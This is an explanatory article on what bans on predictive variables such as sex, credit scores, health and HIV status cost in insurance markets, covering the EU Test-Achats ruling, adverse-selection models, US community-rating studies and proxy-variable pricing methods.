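# What Bans on Predictive Variables Cost: The Evidence After the Fact, and Its Use for AI Restrictions

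## What is a ban on a predictive variable, and what counts as its cost?

Insurers, lenders and employers have to make decisions about people before they know who will crash a car, default on a loan or do a job well. They forecast these outcomes with predictive variables, which are pieces of information about a person such as age, sex, credit history or the result of a genetic test. A ban on a predictive variable is a rule that stops firms from using a piece of information, or from using it in a certain way, even where it forecasts accurately. Officials and industry bodies have usually estimated the cost of these bans in advance, and economists have later studied the effects of some of them. This evidence is now also relevant to legislators and companies that are restricting what AI systems may learn or do and want to know what the restrictions cost.

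### The Test-Achats judgment

Under a 2004 EU directive, insurers had to charge men and women the same price if they were otherwise alike, a practice known as unisex pricing. But member states could exempt types of insurance in which sex was a determining factor in the risk, if accurate statistics supported the difference in price. Belgium used the exemption only for life insurance. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer organisation, and two private individuals asked the Belgian Constitutional Court to annul the Belgian law. That court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the exemption was compatible with the right to equal treatment.

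On 1 March 2011, the European Court of Justice ruled in *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* that the exemption was invalid from 21 December 2012. The Council of the EU, which had adopted the directive, doubted that men and women are in comparable situations when their risks differ. The judges replied that comparability depends on the purpose of the law. Because the directive's purpose was unisex pricing, they reasoned, the legislators had already taken the two sexes to be comparable, and an exemption with no end date worked against that purpose. The judges therefore never had to decide whether sex predicts accidents or early death. The law firm Clifford Chance (2011) pointed out to its clients that the grounds were narrow and that the judges had simply assumed the directive's premise to be correct.

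The judges also left two practical matters open. They saw no need to answer the Belgian court's question about whether an exemption limited to life insurance might survive, and they did not expressly deal with contracts already in force. Temming reports in *Case Note* that German actuaries put the reserves insurers would have needed for those contracts at about €30 billion.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) filled in much of the rest. The rule applied only to new contracts, meaning those for which the last necessary consent came on or after 21 December 2012, so a policy that renewed automatically on its old terms was not covered. Insurers could still record customers' sex and use it to set reserves, buy reinsurance, target advertising and interpret medical facts (a family history of breast cancer means something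 different for a man and for a woman). But they could no longer let it cause differences in what individuals paid or received.

The Commission also let insurers keep variables correlated with sex, as long as these were "true risk factors in their own right". In car insurance, they could use engine size, even though men on average drive more powerful cars, but not the driver's own size or weight. A permitted variable that carries some of the banned variable's information is a proxy, and the more proxies remain, the less the ban changes. Insurers could still use age and disability, and a different directive covered occupational pensions. The "gender ban" therefore applied to one use of one variable in one class of contracts, and any figure for its cost refers only to that.

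### Why a variable can predict without causing

An insurer aims to collect premiums equal in value to the claims it expects to pay. A new customer's own history is usually too short and uneventful to predict their claims, so the insurer groups customers by traits it can observe at the start, estimates each group's average claims from past data and charges accordingly. Later it adjusts the price to the customer's own record, for example with a discount for years without a claim. Schmeiser, Störmer and Wagner (2013), in *Unisex Insurance Pricing*, add that a trait used this way must have a reasonably stable correlation with losses over time, but need not cause them.

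Suppose men have more accidents only because they drive more miles. A man and a woman with the same mileage then present the same risk, but an insurer that cannot check mileage can still predict claims rather well by using sex as a proxy for it. Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General who advised the court in the Belgian case, objected to this practice in her opinion, *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others* (2010). She described sex as "a kind of substitute criterion" and listed factors that may explain differences in life expectancy: occupation, family surroundings, diet, drugs and sport. She granted that these are harder to record and verify than sex, but held that convenience did not justify using sex instead.

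This distinction greatly affects the cost of a ban. If insurers can measure mileage cheaply, they lose little when they can no longer use sex as a variable, and their prices may even become more accurate. If they cannot, they lose the information that sex provided. Even before the ban, insurers did not use all the relevant information, and their prices were imperfect. The political scientist Deborah Mabbett observes in *What is the point of banning discrimination on grounds of sex* that some information is too expensive to collect, that other laws already rule some of it out, and that insurers voluntarily leave some unused. She adds that statistical studies made during the European debate suggested that differences in risk did not always explain the differences in premiums.

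### Other bans of the same kind

Sex is one of several predictive variables whose use has been restricted by law. California, Hawaii and Massachusetts do not let car insurers set prices with credit-based insurance scores, which are computed from credit reports to predict insurance claims rather than loan defaults. Washington State restricted employers' use of job applicants' credit reports in 2007, and a number of other US states have since done the same. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars health insurers and employers, but not life insurers, from using genetic test results. In the 1990s, some US states stopped health insurers from charging sick people more in the markets where individuals and small firms buy cover, and federal law did the same from 2014. The strict form of this rule is community rating, under which everyone in an area pays the same or nearly the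 same price.

### Five things that go by the name of cost

People who object that these bans are costly may mean any of five things. The most common is a transfer, a price change that moves money from one group to another.

The European Commission's *EU rules on gender-neutral pricing in insurance* (2012) gives the example of two 18-year-olds with the same type of car. John pays €1,200 a year for insurance and Mary pays €900. Suppose these prices equal their expected claims, the insurer has no expenses, and it has three customers like John for every one like Mary. Expected claims for the four total €4,500, so the unisex price is €1,125. Mary's premium rises by 25%, the same rise that British officials forecast for young women. She pays €225 more, but the three men together pay €225 less and the claims are unchanged, so the cost to society as a whole is zero.

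Now suppose the cover is voluntary and Mary values hers at €1,000. At €900 she bought it and was €100 better off, but at €1,125 she goes without. The €100 she loses is the second kind of cost, an efficiency loss, which is value that nobody receives. Her departure also leaves only men in the insurer's risk pool (the people whose premiums pay for one another's losses), so the price returns to €1,200 and the men gain nothing. This is a small example of adverse selection, in which people who expect higher losses buy more insurance at a given price and so raise the insurer's average cost. A survey of the premiums people actually paid would find no increase, although here, unlike in the first version, society has lost something.

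Official cost totals can also include transfers. HM Treasury's *UK response to the 1 March European Court of Justice ruling* (2012) estimated that women's motor premiums would rise by £923 million and men's would fall by £628 million, for a "net cost" of about £300 million. But the Treasury also assumed that hardly anyone would leave the motor market, where insurance is compulsory, and that the riskiness of the pool would probably not change. If claims stay the same, the extra £300 million in premiums either pays for new expenses or goes to the insurers. Only the part spent on new expenses is a cost to society, and the rest is a transfer from motorists to insurers.

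A third kind of cost comes from less accurate decisions. A lender without credit histories may refuse people who would have repaid, and an employer with less information may turn down the better candidate. In insurance, a ban can also change behaviour. The Treasury feared that young men with cheaper cover would buy faster cars or drive more dangerously. Any extra crashes would be a loss even if higher premiums for some drivers exactly offset lower premiums for others.

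The fourth cost is compliance, which is the easiest to count. Firms rewrite their pricing models, forms and marketing, and retrain their staff. Those that gave the Treasury a figure put it between £200,000 and £1.1 million each, while others expected to spend millions. Most of this spending happens once, so comparing it with a yearly change in premiums is misleading unless it is spread over time. Adding it to a rise in premiums is worse, because firms may have raised premiums to recover the money, which would then be counted twice.

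Finally, firms may leave the market, as the Treasury thought some insurers might. If their customers find similar cover elsewhere at a similar price, society loses little beyond the trouble of switching. If they find none, or if the remaining firms face less competition and charge more, the harm is lost coverage or a transfer to those firms. Once an analyst has counted that harm, adding a separate cost for the firms' exit would count it twice.

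Transfers still matter. In a standard cost-benefit analysis, the gains and losses of a transfer cancel out and only the administrative expense remains, which is why the legal scholar Eric Posner, quoted by Lienke (2023) in *Justifying Redistributive Regulations*, wrote that "all transfer regulations fail cost-benefit analysis". Critics on both sides of American politics dislike how officials handle transfers. The research organisation Equitable Growth (2023) complained that the government hid real hardship by listing billions of dollars in food-aid cuts as a mere "transfer", and it favoured letting agencies give more weight to a poorer person's dollar. The Competitive Enterprise Institute objects in *The regulatory costs we still aren’t counting* that the US budget office leaves transfer rules out of its totals while admitting that they may impose real costs. Both complaints are fair, and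 reporting who pays and who gains alongside the efficiency loss, but as a separate figure, would address them.

### What the two sides want

Supporters of the bans mostly do not argue from cost. Kokott argued from fairness, on the grounds that sex, like race, is inseparable from a person and beyond that person's control. She said nobody would accept health premiums that varied with skin colour because the risk of skin cancer does, and she saw no reason to protect people less against sex discrimination. In her view, neither a statistical link nor the prospect of higher premiums could justify such discrimination, and lower premiums for the other sex would normally offset any increase.

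Two further arguments apply most strongly to medical and genetic information. One is that some facts about a person are private and no business of an insurer or employer, however well they predict. The other is that people who fear a result will raise their premiums or lose them a job may avoid a test that could have helped their doctors, or stay out of medical research. Unlike the first two arguments, this one depends on a prediction about behaviour, so evidence can count against it.

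Defenders of risk-based pricing also argue that a fair premium matches the customer's expected claims, so it is unfair to make Mary subsidise John. "Insurance should always reflect risk as accurately as possible," a spokesperson for the Association of British Insurers said in Insurance Times' *Why insurers believe gender must continue to be a factor*. HM Treasury agreed that nobody should be treated unfairly because of their sex, but wanted firms to be free to act on sound analysis of relevant risks. It also argued that accurate prices are efficient because they keep low-risk customers in the market and discourage risky behaviour.

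Both camps would treat like cases alike, but they disagree about what makes two customers alike. More accident data will not settle that disagreement, and neither does public opinion. In 2011, Schmeiser and colleagues asked 5,108 people in five European countries how much they agreed with using various traits in pricing, from 1 (do not agree) to 5 (agree completely). Sex scored about 3.3 for car insurance but only 2.1 for annuities, which pay a retirement income for life. For both products, the sex that gained from the distinction was more willing to accept it.

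### Forecasts and retrospective studies

The efficiency argument, at least, can be tested, but the test depends on whether the data come from before or after the ban. A forecast is an estimate of a ban's effects made before the ban takes effect. The Treasury's figures are a forecast, and so is a simulation on earlier data. *Redistribution by insurance market regulation* (Finkelstein, Poterba and Rothschild, 2009), for example, modelled a ban on pricing by gender in Britain's compulsory annuity market and found that insurers could undo up to half of the transfer from men to women by changing the contracts they offered. Even a good model's results depend on assumptions about how firms and customers will respond.

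A retrospective study uses data from after the ban took effect to estimate what the ban changed. It replaces some assumptions with observed behaviour, but it still needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the ban. Comparing prices before and after the ban is not enough, because prices also change for other reasons. The Commission noted in December 2012 that British car insurance was already getting cheaper, partly through competition, so a ban could have made prices higher than they would otherwise have been even while the average fell. Researchers often use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in an affected group over the same period. Men cannot serve as the unaffected group for women here, because the ban changes their premiums too. The subtraction would show how much the gap between the sexes narrowed,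 but not how the ban affected the overall price level.

A study published after a ban does not necessarily measure the ban's effects. In 2019 the British government published a review of the ban, HM Treasury's *The Use of Gender in Pricing Insurance Policies*, which relied largely on interviews with trade associations, insurers and price comparison websites. Interviewees reported high initial expenses but no significant continuing ones. The review concluded that the ban's effects were too hard to separate from other changes in the market since 2012.

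## When does losing a variable drive low-risk buyers away?

In the earlier example, Mary dropped her cover because the unisex price was more than the cover was worth to her, and the men's price then went back up. In a larger market, that increase could push out more low-risk customers, which would raise the price again. Economists call this a death spiral if it continues until only the customers with the highest expected claims remain. It can also stop after a few people have left, and simple algebra shows where.

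### A worked example

Suppose an insurance market has two groups of equal size. Claims average £600 a year per person in the low-risk group and £1,000 in the high-risk group. Insurers sell one standard policy, have no expenses and compete until the price just covers average claims. When they can tell the groups apart, they charge £600 and £1,000, and everyone buys.

Now the law bans the variable that separates the groups, so insurers must charge everyone the same price, P. High-risk people all still buy, because their price has fallen. In the low-risk group, the share that buys is

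q = 1 − b(P − 600)

where b is the fraction of the group that leaves for each £1 the price rises above £600. If b is 0.0005, an extra £100 drives away 5% of them.

If nobody left, the common price would be £800. But at £800, 10% of the low-risk group leave, which raises the average claim to about £810.50, so a few more leave. To find where this stops, set the price equal to the average cost of the people who buy:

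P = (600q + 1,000) / (q + 1)

Multiplying out gives q(P − 600) = 1,000 − P. In words, the extra money that low-risk buyers pay equals the discount that high-risk buyers get. Write x for the low-risk surcharge, P − 600, and replace q with 1 − bx:

(1 − bx)x = 400 − x, or bx² − 2x + 400 = 0

x = (1 − √(1 − 400b)) / b

With b at 0.0005, x is about £211, so the price settles at about £811 and 10.6% of the low-risk group leave. The equation's other solution would make the share of low-risk buyers negative.

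The low-risk people who leave would have bought cover at £600 but not at £811. Because the demand line is straight, they valued it on average at halfway between the two prices, about £106 more than it cost to provide. Multiplying £106 by the 10.6% of low-risk people who leave gives an efficiency loss of about £11 per low-risk person. Those who stay pay £211 more each, which is £189 when averaged over the whole low-risk group. That £189 is a transfer to high-risk people, who each save the same amount.

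The loss and the transfer add up to £200 for every value of b up to 0.0025. Over that range, the ban costs the low-risk group the same amount, and price sensitivity determines only how much of it reaches the high-risk group.

| b | Common price | Low-risk people who leave | Efficiency loss per low-risk person | Transfer per low-risk person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £800 | 0% | £0 | £200 |
| 0.0005 | £811 | 10.6% | £11 | £189 |
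| 0.001 | £825 | 22.5% | £25 | £175 |
| 0.002 | £876 | 55.3% | £76 | £124 |
| 0.0024 | £933 | 80% | £133 | £67 |
| 0.0025 | £1,000 | 100% | £200 | £0 |
| 0.005 | £1,000 | 100% | £100 | £0 |

Once b reaches 0.0025, no price below £1,000 covers the claims, so the whole low-risk group leaves. The high-risk group pays £1,000, as it did before the ban, so it gains nothing. At higher values of b, the loss is smaller, because people that sensitive to price valued the cover at little more than its cost.

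A collapse can also be slow. If b is 0.0025 and insurers reset the price once a year to match the previous year's claims, the price rises from £800 in the first year to £867, £900, £920 and £933 in the next four. A sixth of the low-risk group are still buying in the fifth year. A study of the first two years would miss much of the decline.

### What makes a market shrink or collapse

The gap between the groups matters as much as price sensitivity. If the gap in expected costs is g instead of £400, the share of low-risk people who stay is √(1 − bg), and the whole group leaves once b times g reaches 1. With a gap of £100 and b still at 0.0005, only 2.5% leave. The transfer falls to about a quarter, but the efficiency loss falls from £11 to about 64p. Banning a weak predictor can therefore transfer a fair amount of money with very little efficiency loss.

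A few very expensive customers can greatly raise the common price. Clemens (2014), in *Regulatory Redistribution in the Market for Health Insurance*, gives an example of 300 people: 200 with expected health costs of $3,000, 80 with $5,000 and 20 with $10,000. They differ in how much they value insurance, and each policy costs $1,300 to administer. When premiums follow expected costs, 67% of the 300 buy insurance, but only 3% do under a common price. If a public programme covers the 20 most expensive people, the common price falls enough for 52% of the original 300 to buy private cover.

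A ban also removes only the price differences that insurers were charging. Fleitas, Gowrisankaran and Lo Sasso (2025), in *Reclassification Risk in the Small Group Health Insurance Market*, studied a large US insurer's small-firm business before federal community rating and found that the insurer passed only 11% of a change in health risk into premiums. *The goal of risk equalization in regulated competitive health insurance markets* (van de Ven, Hamstra and colleagues, 2022) gives several reasons why insurers hold back, including the expense of collecting information, fear for the firm's reputation and the small size of some risk groups.

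Buyers must also know something about their own risk and act on it. A healthy person who believes they are average may think £811 is a fair price and stay. A person who knows they are likely to claim may buy more cover than before, which is why insurers worry about customers who have seen their own genetic test results. This matters most for products such as life insurance, where customers choose how much cover to buy.

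If the law makes everyone buy the same policy, b is in effect zero, the price is £800 and the ban only transfers money between buyers. Compulsory motor insurance is close to this, although drivers can still choose between basic and fuller cover. In voluntary markets, people are quicker to leave if they have a cheaper alternative, but they also lose less by leaving. For some Americans, the alternative to health insurance is emergency care, which hospitals must provide even to people who cannot pay.

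Low-risk buyers can often choose a smaller policy instead of going uninsured. Buchmueller and DiNardo (2002), in *Did Community Rating Induce an Adverse Selection Death Spiral?*, point out that a standard economic model of insurance, by Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz, does not predict that a common price will reduce the number of people insured. In that model, low-risk people switch to less complete cover that high-risk people find unattractive, which leaves them worse off but still insured. The number insured falls only if no suitable smaller policy exists, for example because the law sets high minimum benefits, or if low-risk people would rather go without insurance than buy a smaller policy.

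Insurers also respond, because at a common price they can expect to profit from low-risk customers and lose money on high-risk ones. Van de Ven and colleagues warn that an insurer may then neglect the treatments that expensive patients care about, so that those patients go elsewhere. The Netherlands and Switzerland counter this with risk equalisation, which compensates insurers for covering people with high expected costs. These payments give insurers less reason to avoid sick customers. But if insurers fund the payments themselves, the average premium does not fall, and healthy people have as much reason to leave as before.

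### Is a ban always inefficient?

In the worked example, lifting the ban would make each low-risk person £200 better off and each high-risk person £189 worse off. The low-risk group could pay the high-risk group £189 each in compensation and still keep £11. The economists Keith Crocker and Arthur Snow used this kind of test in *The Efficiency Effects of Categorical Discrimination in the Insurance Industry* (1986) and concluded that banning a variable is inefficient if insurers can observe it for free, because the winners from its use could compensate the losers. If the variable is costly to collect, they found that the ban's effect on efficiency is ambiguous.

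In *The Efficiency of Categorical Discrimination in Insurance Markets* (2011), Casey Rothschild extended the case against bans to variables that insurers must pay to use. In Rothschild's alternative to a ban, the government provides everyone with partial insurance on equal terms and lets insurers price the rest as they like. Both the original argument and Rothschild's extension compare a ban with a better policy that a government could adopt. If a government lifts the ban without adopting that policy, high-risk people pay more, so the arguments do not show that everyone would benefit.

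Liran Einav and Amy Finkelstein (2011) analysed what happens to total welfare when nobody arranges compensation. Palmucci and Dague (2014), in *The Welfare Effects of Banning Risk-Rated Pricing in Health Insurance Markets*, draw on that work for a simple rule. If buyers know nothing about their risk beyond what insurers already price, a ban lowers total welfare, because it creates adverse selection where there was none. If buyers do know more, welfare can go up or down, depending on demand and costs. (Their own simulation, for Chile, forecast a loss.)

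A ban could help if some members of the high-risk group know that they are healthier than the group's average. At £1,000 they go without insurance, even though they value it at more than they would cost to insure. At a common price of about £811 they buy it, and the value they gain could exceed the value lost when low-risk people leave. The worked example rules this out by assuming that all high-risk people buy at either price.

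It also treats people as permanently low-risk or high-risk. In health insurance, a low-risk person can become high-risk by falling ill, and may want protection against the higher premiums that would follow. Community rating provides that protection, and some insurers provide it voluntarily. Fleitas and colleagues estimate that the pricing they observed already gave customers 55% of the welfare they would gain if community rating replaced fully health-based premiums.

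Geruso (2017), in *Demand heterogeneity in insurance markets*, argues that subsidies cannot remove the efficiency cost of a common price if people with the same expected costs value insurance differently, although many economists have thought that the right subsidies could. Suppose a young man would cost £500 to insure and values cover at £650, while an older woman would cost £900 and values it at £800. The efficient outcome is for him to buy cover and for her not to. At a common price of £650 or less, both would buy; above £800, neither would; and in between, only she would. Charging them different prices could achieve the efficient outcome.

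Geruso studied the plan choices and medical claims of a large employer's workers. At the same expected medical spending, workers in their fifties were 50% more likely than those aged 18 to 29 to choose the more generous plan, and women's choices also differed from men's. The prices that would maximise total value were about 2.4 times as high for the oldest workers as for the youngest. Under the best common price, men and younger workers bought too little cover. These results come from a single employer and depend on the assumption that workers' choices are a good measure of what insurance is worth to them. If young people underestimate their risks, part of the difference in demand comes from that mistake rather than from a preference that should influence prices.

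### New York after 1993

Health insurance is a good place to look for a collapse, because health strongly predicts costs and many people can choose not to buy. In April 1993, New York introduced pure community rating for individuals and for firms with 3 to 50 employees. Insurers could vary a plan's price by region and household type, but not by age, sex or health. The state also required them to accept all applicants, so studies of the reform measure the combined effect of both rules.

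According to state data that Buchmueller and DiNardo cite, premiums rose by at least 20% for 40% of people with individual policies and fell by at least 20% for 18%. One insurer, Mutual of Omaha, raised its rates for single men under 30 by 170%. Enrolment in the individual and small-firm markets fell by 2.4% over the two years after the reform, but it had already fallen by 8.6% in the six months before, so the later decline is weak evidence that the reform drove buyers away.

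Buchmueller and DiNardo used national survey data from 1987 to 1996 to estimate what would have happened in New York without the reform. They compared New York with Pennsylvania, which had passed no reform, and Connecticut, which still let insurers price by age and sex. In each state, they measured how coverage changed among the self-employed and workers in small firms, relative to workers in large firms, whom the reform did not directly affect. They then subtracted the neighbouring states' relative change from New York's.

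Over the full period, private coverage in New York fell by 1.6 percentage points relative to the neighbouring states, with a standard error of 0.9. But coverage in New York had been falling relative to Pennsylvania since before 1991, so Buchmueller and DiNardo preferred an estimate that starts in that year. That estimate is almost exactly zero, with a standard error of 1.4 points, which is precise enough to rule out a mass exodus but not a fall of two points.

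The ages of insured people were also evidence against a death spiral. New York's insured population became older after 1993, as critics of the reform had pointed out, but so did Pennsylvania's and Connecticut's. Coverage also did not fall more among workers under 40, who faced the largest price increases.

After the reform, the market shifted towards health maintenance organisations (HMOs), which usually charge less than traditional plans but restrict patients' choice of doctors and treatments. Among small firms that offered insurance, the share offering an HMO rose by about 24 percentage points more in New York than in the two neighbouring states. In the individual market, the HMOs' share rose from 8% in March 1993 to 25% in April 1995. This matches the Rothschild–Stiglitz model's prediction that low-risk people will keep their insurance but move to a more limited kind. That loss does not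 show up in a count of the uninsured. The reform also failed to increase the number of people with insurance, which had been its supporters' main hope.

### Evidence of a larger fall

Clemens disputes the finding of no effect. He compared coverage in 1988–1992 and 1996–1997 for families with children and at least one full-time worker. In New York, Maine and Vermont, which adopted community rating in 1993, private coverage among those who depended on the individual and small-firm markets fell by about 9.5 percentage points relative to other states. The uninsured share rose from 16% to 29% by 1997. New York supplied about three-quarters of the observations from the three states.

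Clemens attributes the disagreement mainly to timing. Earlier studies averaged the effect over several years, while he measured it when coverage was near its lowest, after the losses had grown. The slow collapse in the worked example shows how this could happen. But Clemens also looked only at families with children, and he compared New York with every state without community rating, including distant ones with different economies. Buchmueller and DiNardo used neighbouring states where unemployment had moved closely with New York's. Clemens obtained a similar figure when he added workers in large firms as a comparison, but he concedes that their coverage is more stable than that of workers in small firms, so a regional shock that mainly hit small firms could still account for part of his estimate.

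Coverage later recovered, and by 2006 the uninsured share in the three states was down to 17%. Clemens links this to the expansion of Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, which took in many adults in poor health and so removed some of the most expensive people to insure from the private pool. If he is right, how much community rating reduces coverage depends heavily on what else the government provides.

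Studies of who bought individual policies agree more closely. A study by the economist Lo Sasso and Ithai Lurie, which Lo Sasso summarised in 2011, followed households in several states from 1990 to 2000. After community rating, people in excellent health were 22% less likely to have an individual policy, and for young, unmarried men in excellent health the drop was between 54% and 59%. People in poor health were 34% to 49% more likely to have one. These changes roughly cancelled out, so total coverage in the individual market did not clearly change. The share of people in poor health with any health insurance did not rise significantly either, which suggests that many of those who gained individual policies had switched from another kind of insurance.

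A paper published by HHS, the US health department, found that limits on risk-based pricing lowered premiums for high-risk people but increased the number of people without insurance. The limits had little effect on risk pooling, because insurers in unregulated states already pooled risks to a large extent.

Curto (2022) studied the policies that older Americans buy to supplement Medicare, the public programme for people over 65. It compared people living within 25 miles of a border between states with different rules. New York, Connecticut and Maine had community rating, while six neighbouring states instead guaranteed that existing customers could renew. Community rating led to substantial adverse selection. People on either side of a border are otherwise similar, so regional differences affect this comparison less than they would a comparison of whole states.

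### New Jersey's shrinking market

New Jersey introduced pure community rating for individual policies in August 1993 and required insurers to accept everyone. Enrolment in the new programme grew from about 52,000 in early 1994 to 186,130 at the end of 1995, then fell to 84,968 by the end of 2001. Monheit, Cantor and colleagues (2004), in *Community Rating And Sustainable Individual Health Insurance Markets In New Jersey*, found other signs of a death spiral. Between 1996 and 2000, the yearly premium for the most generous plan they tracked rose from $4,245 to $10,231, while that for an HMO plan rose only from $2,702 to $4,001. The average age of new adult customers rose from 42 in 1996 to 48 in 2002.

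But other things were changing at the same time. The state reimbursed insurers for part of their losses, which encouraged small companies to attract customers with very low prices. When these companies raised their prices (one of them by 415% in two years), customers left, and eight small insurers accounted for about half of the enrolment losses in that period. The state also closed a subsidy scheme that had helped as many as 20,000 people pay their premiums. The economy was growing, and more people could get insurance through an employer. In 2000, workers with employer cover paid an average of $486 a year towards it, a small fraction of the price of any individual plan.

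These causes are less convincing for the years after 1998, when enrolment kept falling by about 3% a quarter. Between 1996 and 2000, enrolment in New Jersey's programme fell by 41%, while individual coverage nationally fell by only 4%. Even so, Monheit and colleagues had no comparable state as a control, and they declined to attribute the decline to community rating. In a later presentation, Cantor (2005) added that the individual market was already failing before the reforms, and that enrolment stabilised in 2002. New Jersey is therefore a good example of a market that shrank under community rating, but the evidence does not show how much of the shrinkage community rating caused.

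### The District of Columbia's ban on HIV testing

Insurers can also leave a market or try to overturn the law. Clemens reports that Kentucky adopted community rating in 1996 and repealed it two years later because so many insurers had left. The District of Columbia's ban on HIV testing did not last long either.

In November 1985, D.C. councilmember John Ray proposed a five-year moratorium on AIDS testing by health, life and disability insurers. According to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case, Ray thought insurers had panicked and were relying on a test whose accuracy and predictive value nobody had properly established. The bill would have made the District the only US jurisdiction to outlaw every kind of AIDS test by insurers. The D.C. Council's *Prohibition of Discrimination in the Provision of Insurance Act of 1986* (1986) put the ban into effect on 7 August 1986.

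Most of the conditions for a collapse were present. AIDS was fatal, so if the test worked as insurers believed, a positive result meant a far higher chance of an early claim. People could learn their status before deciding whether to buy life insurance, and how much. Institutional Investor's *Bungling the AIDS crisis* reports that insurers were already accusing people of applying for life insurance after an AIDS diagnosis, and that Prudential said it had refused twelve such claims worth well over $1 million in total. But the accusations came from companies with an interest in testing, and they concerned people who had allegedly hidden a diagnosis, which is fraud rather than ordinary adverse selection.

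Insurers challenged the law in federal district court in *Am. Council of Life Ins. v. District of Columbia* (1986). They argued that using the test for ordinary insurance purposes was not discrimination, so the ban had no rational connection to its aim. The District replied that it wanted to prevent unjustified discrimination and keep insurance widely available. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AIDS Pushed as National Political Issue*, life and medical insurers also opposed the law alongside conservative groups, and two members of Congress tried to block it after the council approved it.

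The D.C. Council itself ended the ban before the proposed five years were over. Its *Prohibition of Discrimination in the Provision of Insurance Amendment Act of 1988* (1989) allowed testing and strengthened confidentiality rules. The council passed the act in December 1988, and it took effect on 16 March 1989, about two years and seven months after the original law. Under the amended code, insurers apply their standard underwriting practices to people who test positive under a city-certified protocol. The episode shows how strongly insurers resisted losing this variable, but it provides no estimate of how many residents would have bought or dropped insurance because of the ban.

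The rest of the 1986 Act survived, and in May 2026 the District extended it. The amendment bars insurers from considering a person's use of HIV-prevention drugs when they decide whether to issue life, disability or long-term care insurance, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2025). People who take these drugs as prevention do not have HIV, so insurers should lose much less information than they did in 1986.

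## How much of a banned variable do the remaining variables restore?

In the example above, insurers that lost the banned variable had no other way to tell low-risk customers from high-risk ones, but real insurers usually have other information. After the EU banned pricing by gender, car insurers could still ask about a driver's age, job, address and car, and men and women differ on several of these. A ban's cost therefore depends partly on how well the remaining variables can substitute for the missing one.

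### Engine size as a proxy for sex

Oxera's *Gender and insurance* (2011), which draws on the economics consultancy's study for the Association of British Insurers, illustrates this with 100 women and 100 men. Insuring a 1-litre car costs £1,000 for a woman and £1,500 for a man, and insuring a 3-litre car costs twice as much for either sex. Seventy of the women drive 1-litre cars and 70 of the men drive 3-litre cars.

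If the insurer stops using sex but keeps using engine size, the premiums for each engine size must still cover that group's claims. Men make up 70% of the drivers of 3-litre cars, so the unisex price for those cars is 0.3 × £2,000 + 0.7 × £3,000 = £2,700. The price for 1-litre cars is £1,150. The larger engine therefore costs 2.35 times as much to insure, although it only doubles the risk for any given driver. The rest of the difference arises because a larger share of the drivers of 3-litre cars are men.

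Oxera also calculated prices that keep the true ratio of 2, which are £1,250 and £2,500. The averages below follow from its figures.

| Pricing rule | 1-litre car | 3-litre car | Average for women | Average for men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex used | £1,000 (women), £1,500 (men) | £2,000 (women), £3,000 (men) | £1,300 | £2,550 | £1,250 |
| Sex dropped | £1,150 | £2,700 | £1,615 | £2,235 | £620 |
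| True engine ratio kept | £1,250 | £2,500 | £1,625 | £2,125 | £500 |

Men would pay £500 more than women on average even at the neutral prices, because more of them drive large cars. The gap after the ban is £620, so only £120 of it is a proxy effect. A study that counted the whole £620 as disguised sex discrimination would overstate the proxy effect about fivefold.

The proxy effect grows quickly as the two variables become more closely related. If 99% of 3-litre drivers were men and 99% of 1-litre drivers were women, most people would pay almost what they paid before the ban. The few women with 3-litre cars would pay close to £3,000.

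### The algebra of a missing variable

Suppose a driver's expected claims are

y = a + βx + γz

where x is 1 for a 3-litre car and 0 for a 1-litre car, and z is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. An insurer that drops z and fits claims to x alone does not get β as its estimate of the engine's effect. It gets

β + γδ

where δ is the share of men among 3-litre drivers minus their share among 1-litre drivers. Statisticians call the extra term, γδ, omitted-variable bias. In Oxera's example, the larger engine adds £1,250 on average across the sexes, being male adds £750 on average across the engines, and δ is 0.4. The fitted engine effect is therefore £1,250 + £750 × 0.4 = £1,550, which is the difference between £2,700 and £1,150.

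Of that £1,550, £300 reflects the driver's sex rather than engine size. Men are 40 percentage points more likely than women to drive the larger car, so the £300 adds £120 to the average gap between the sexes. That is 16% of the £750 that the insurer used to charge for being male. In a linear model, the share of the direct difference that a single proxy restores equals the square of its correlation with the banned variable, and the correlation between sex and engine size here is 0.4. A correlation of 0.3 would restore 9% of the difference, and a correlation of 0.9 would restore 81%.

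When several variables are still permitted, the share restored is the fraction of the banned variable's variation that they can jointly explain. An insurer with many weak proxies may therefore recover more than it could from any one of them.

### Dropping the variable or averaging it out

The simplest way to comply with a ban is to drop the variable and refit the model, but proxies then take over some of its effect. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed an alternative and illustrated it with data from a US system for profiling unemployed workers. The analyst first estimates the full model, including the banned variable. For predictions, the analyst keeps the estimated effects of the permitted variables but sets the banned variable to its average for everyone. In Oxera's example, this produces the neutral prices of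 £1,250 and £2,500.

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, worked out a general version that fits any statistical model, including a neural network. Let μ(x, d) be the expected claims of a person with permitted characteristics x and banned characteristic d. The two prices are

Dropping: price(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d | x)

Averaging: price(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d)

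where the sum runs over the values of d. Only the weights differ. Dropping uses the share of women among people with the same permitted characteristics as the customer, whereas averaging uses the share of women among all customers.

Lindholm and colleagues give a made-up health insurance example in which women are 85% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers, and claim more often than men. Smokers pay 30% more than non-smokers if the insurer drops sex, and 9% more if it averages sex out. Women cause 53.6% of the claims, but pay 47.8% of total premiums if the insurer drops sex and 45.7% if it averages sex out. If women in the example smoked less than men, the proxy effect from dropping sex would instead make smoking look safer than it is.

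Averaging predicts less well than dropping. The price from dropping is the best prediction that the permitted variables allow, because it uses all the information in them, including the information about sex that averaging is designed to discard. Pope and Sydnor's claim that their method maintains accuracy comes from comparing it with a rule that also bans the contentious correlated variables.

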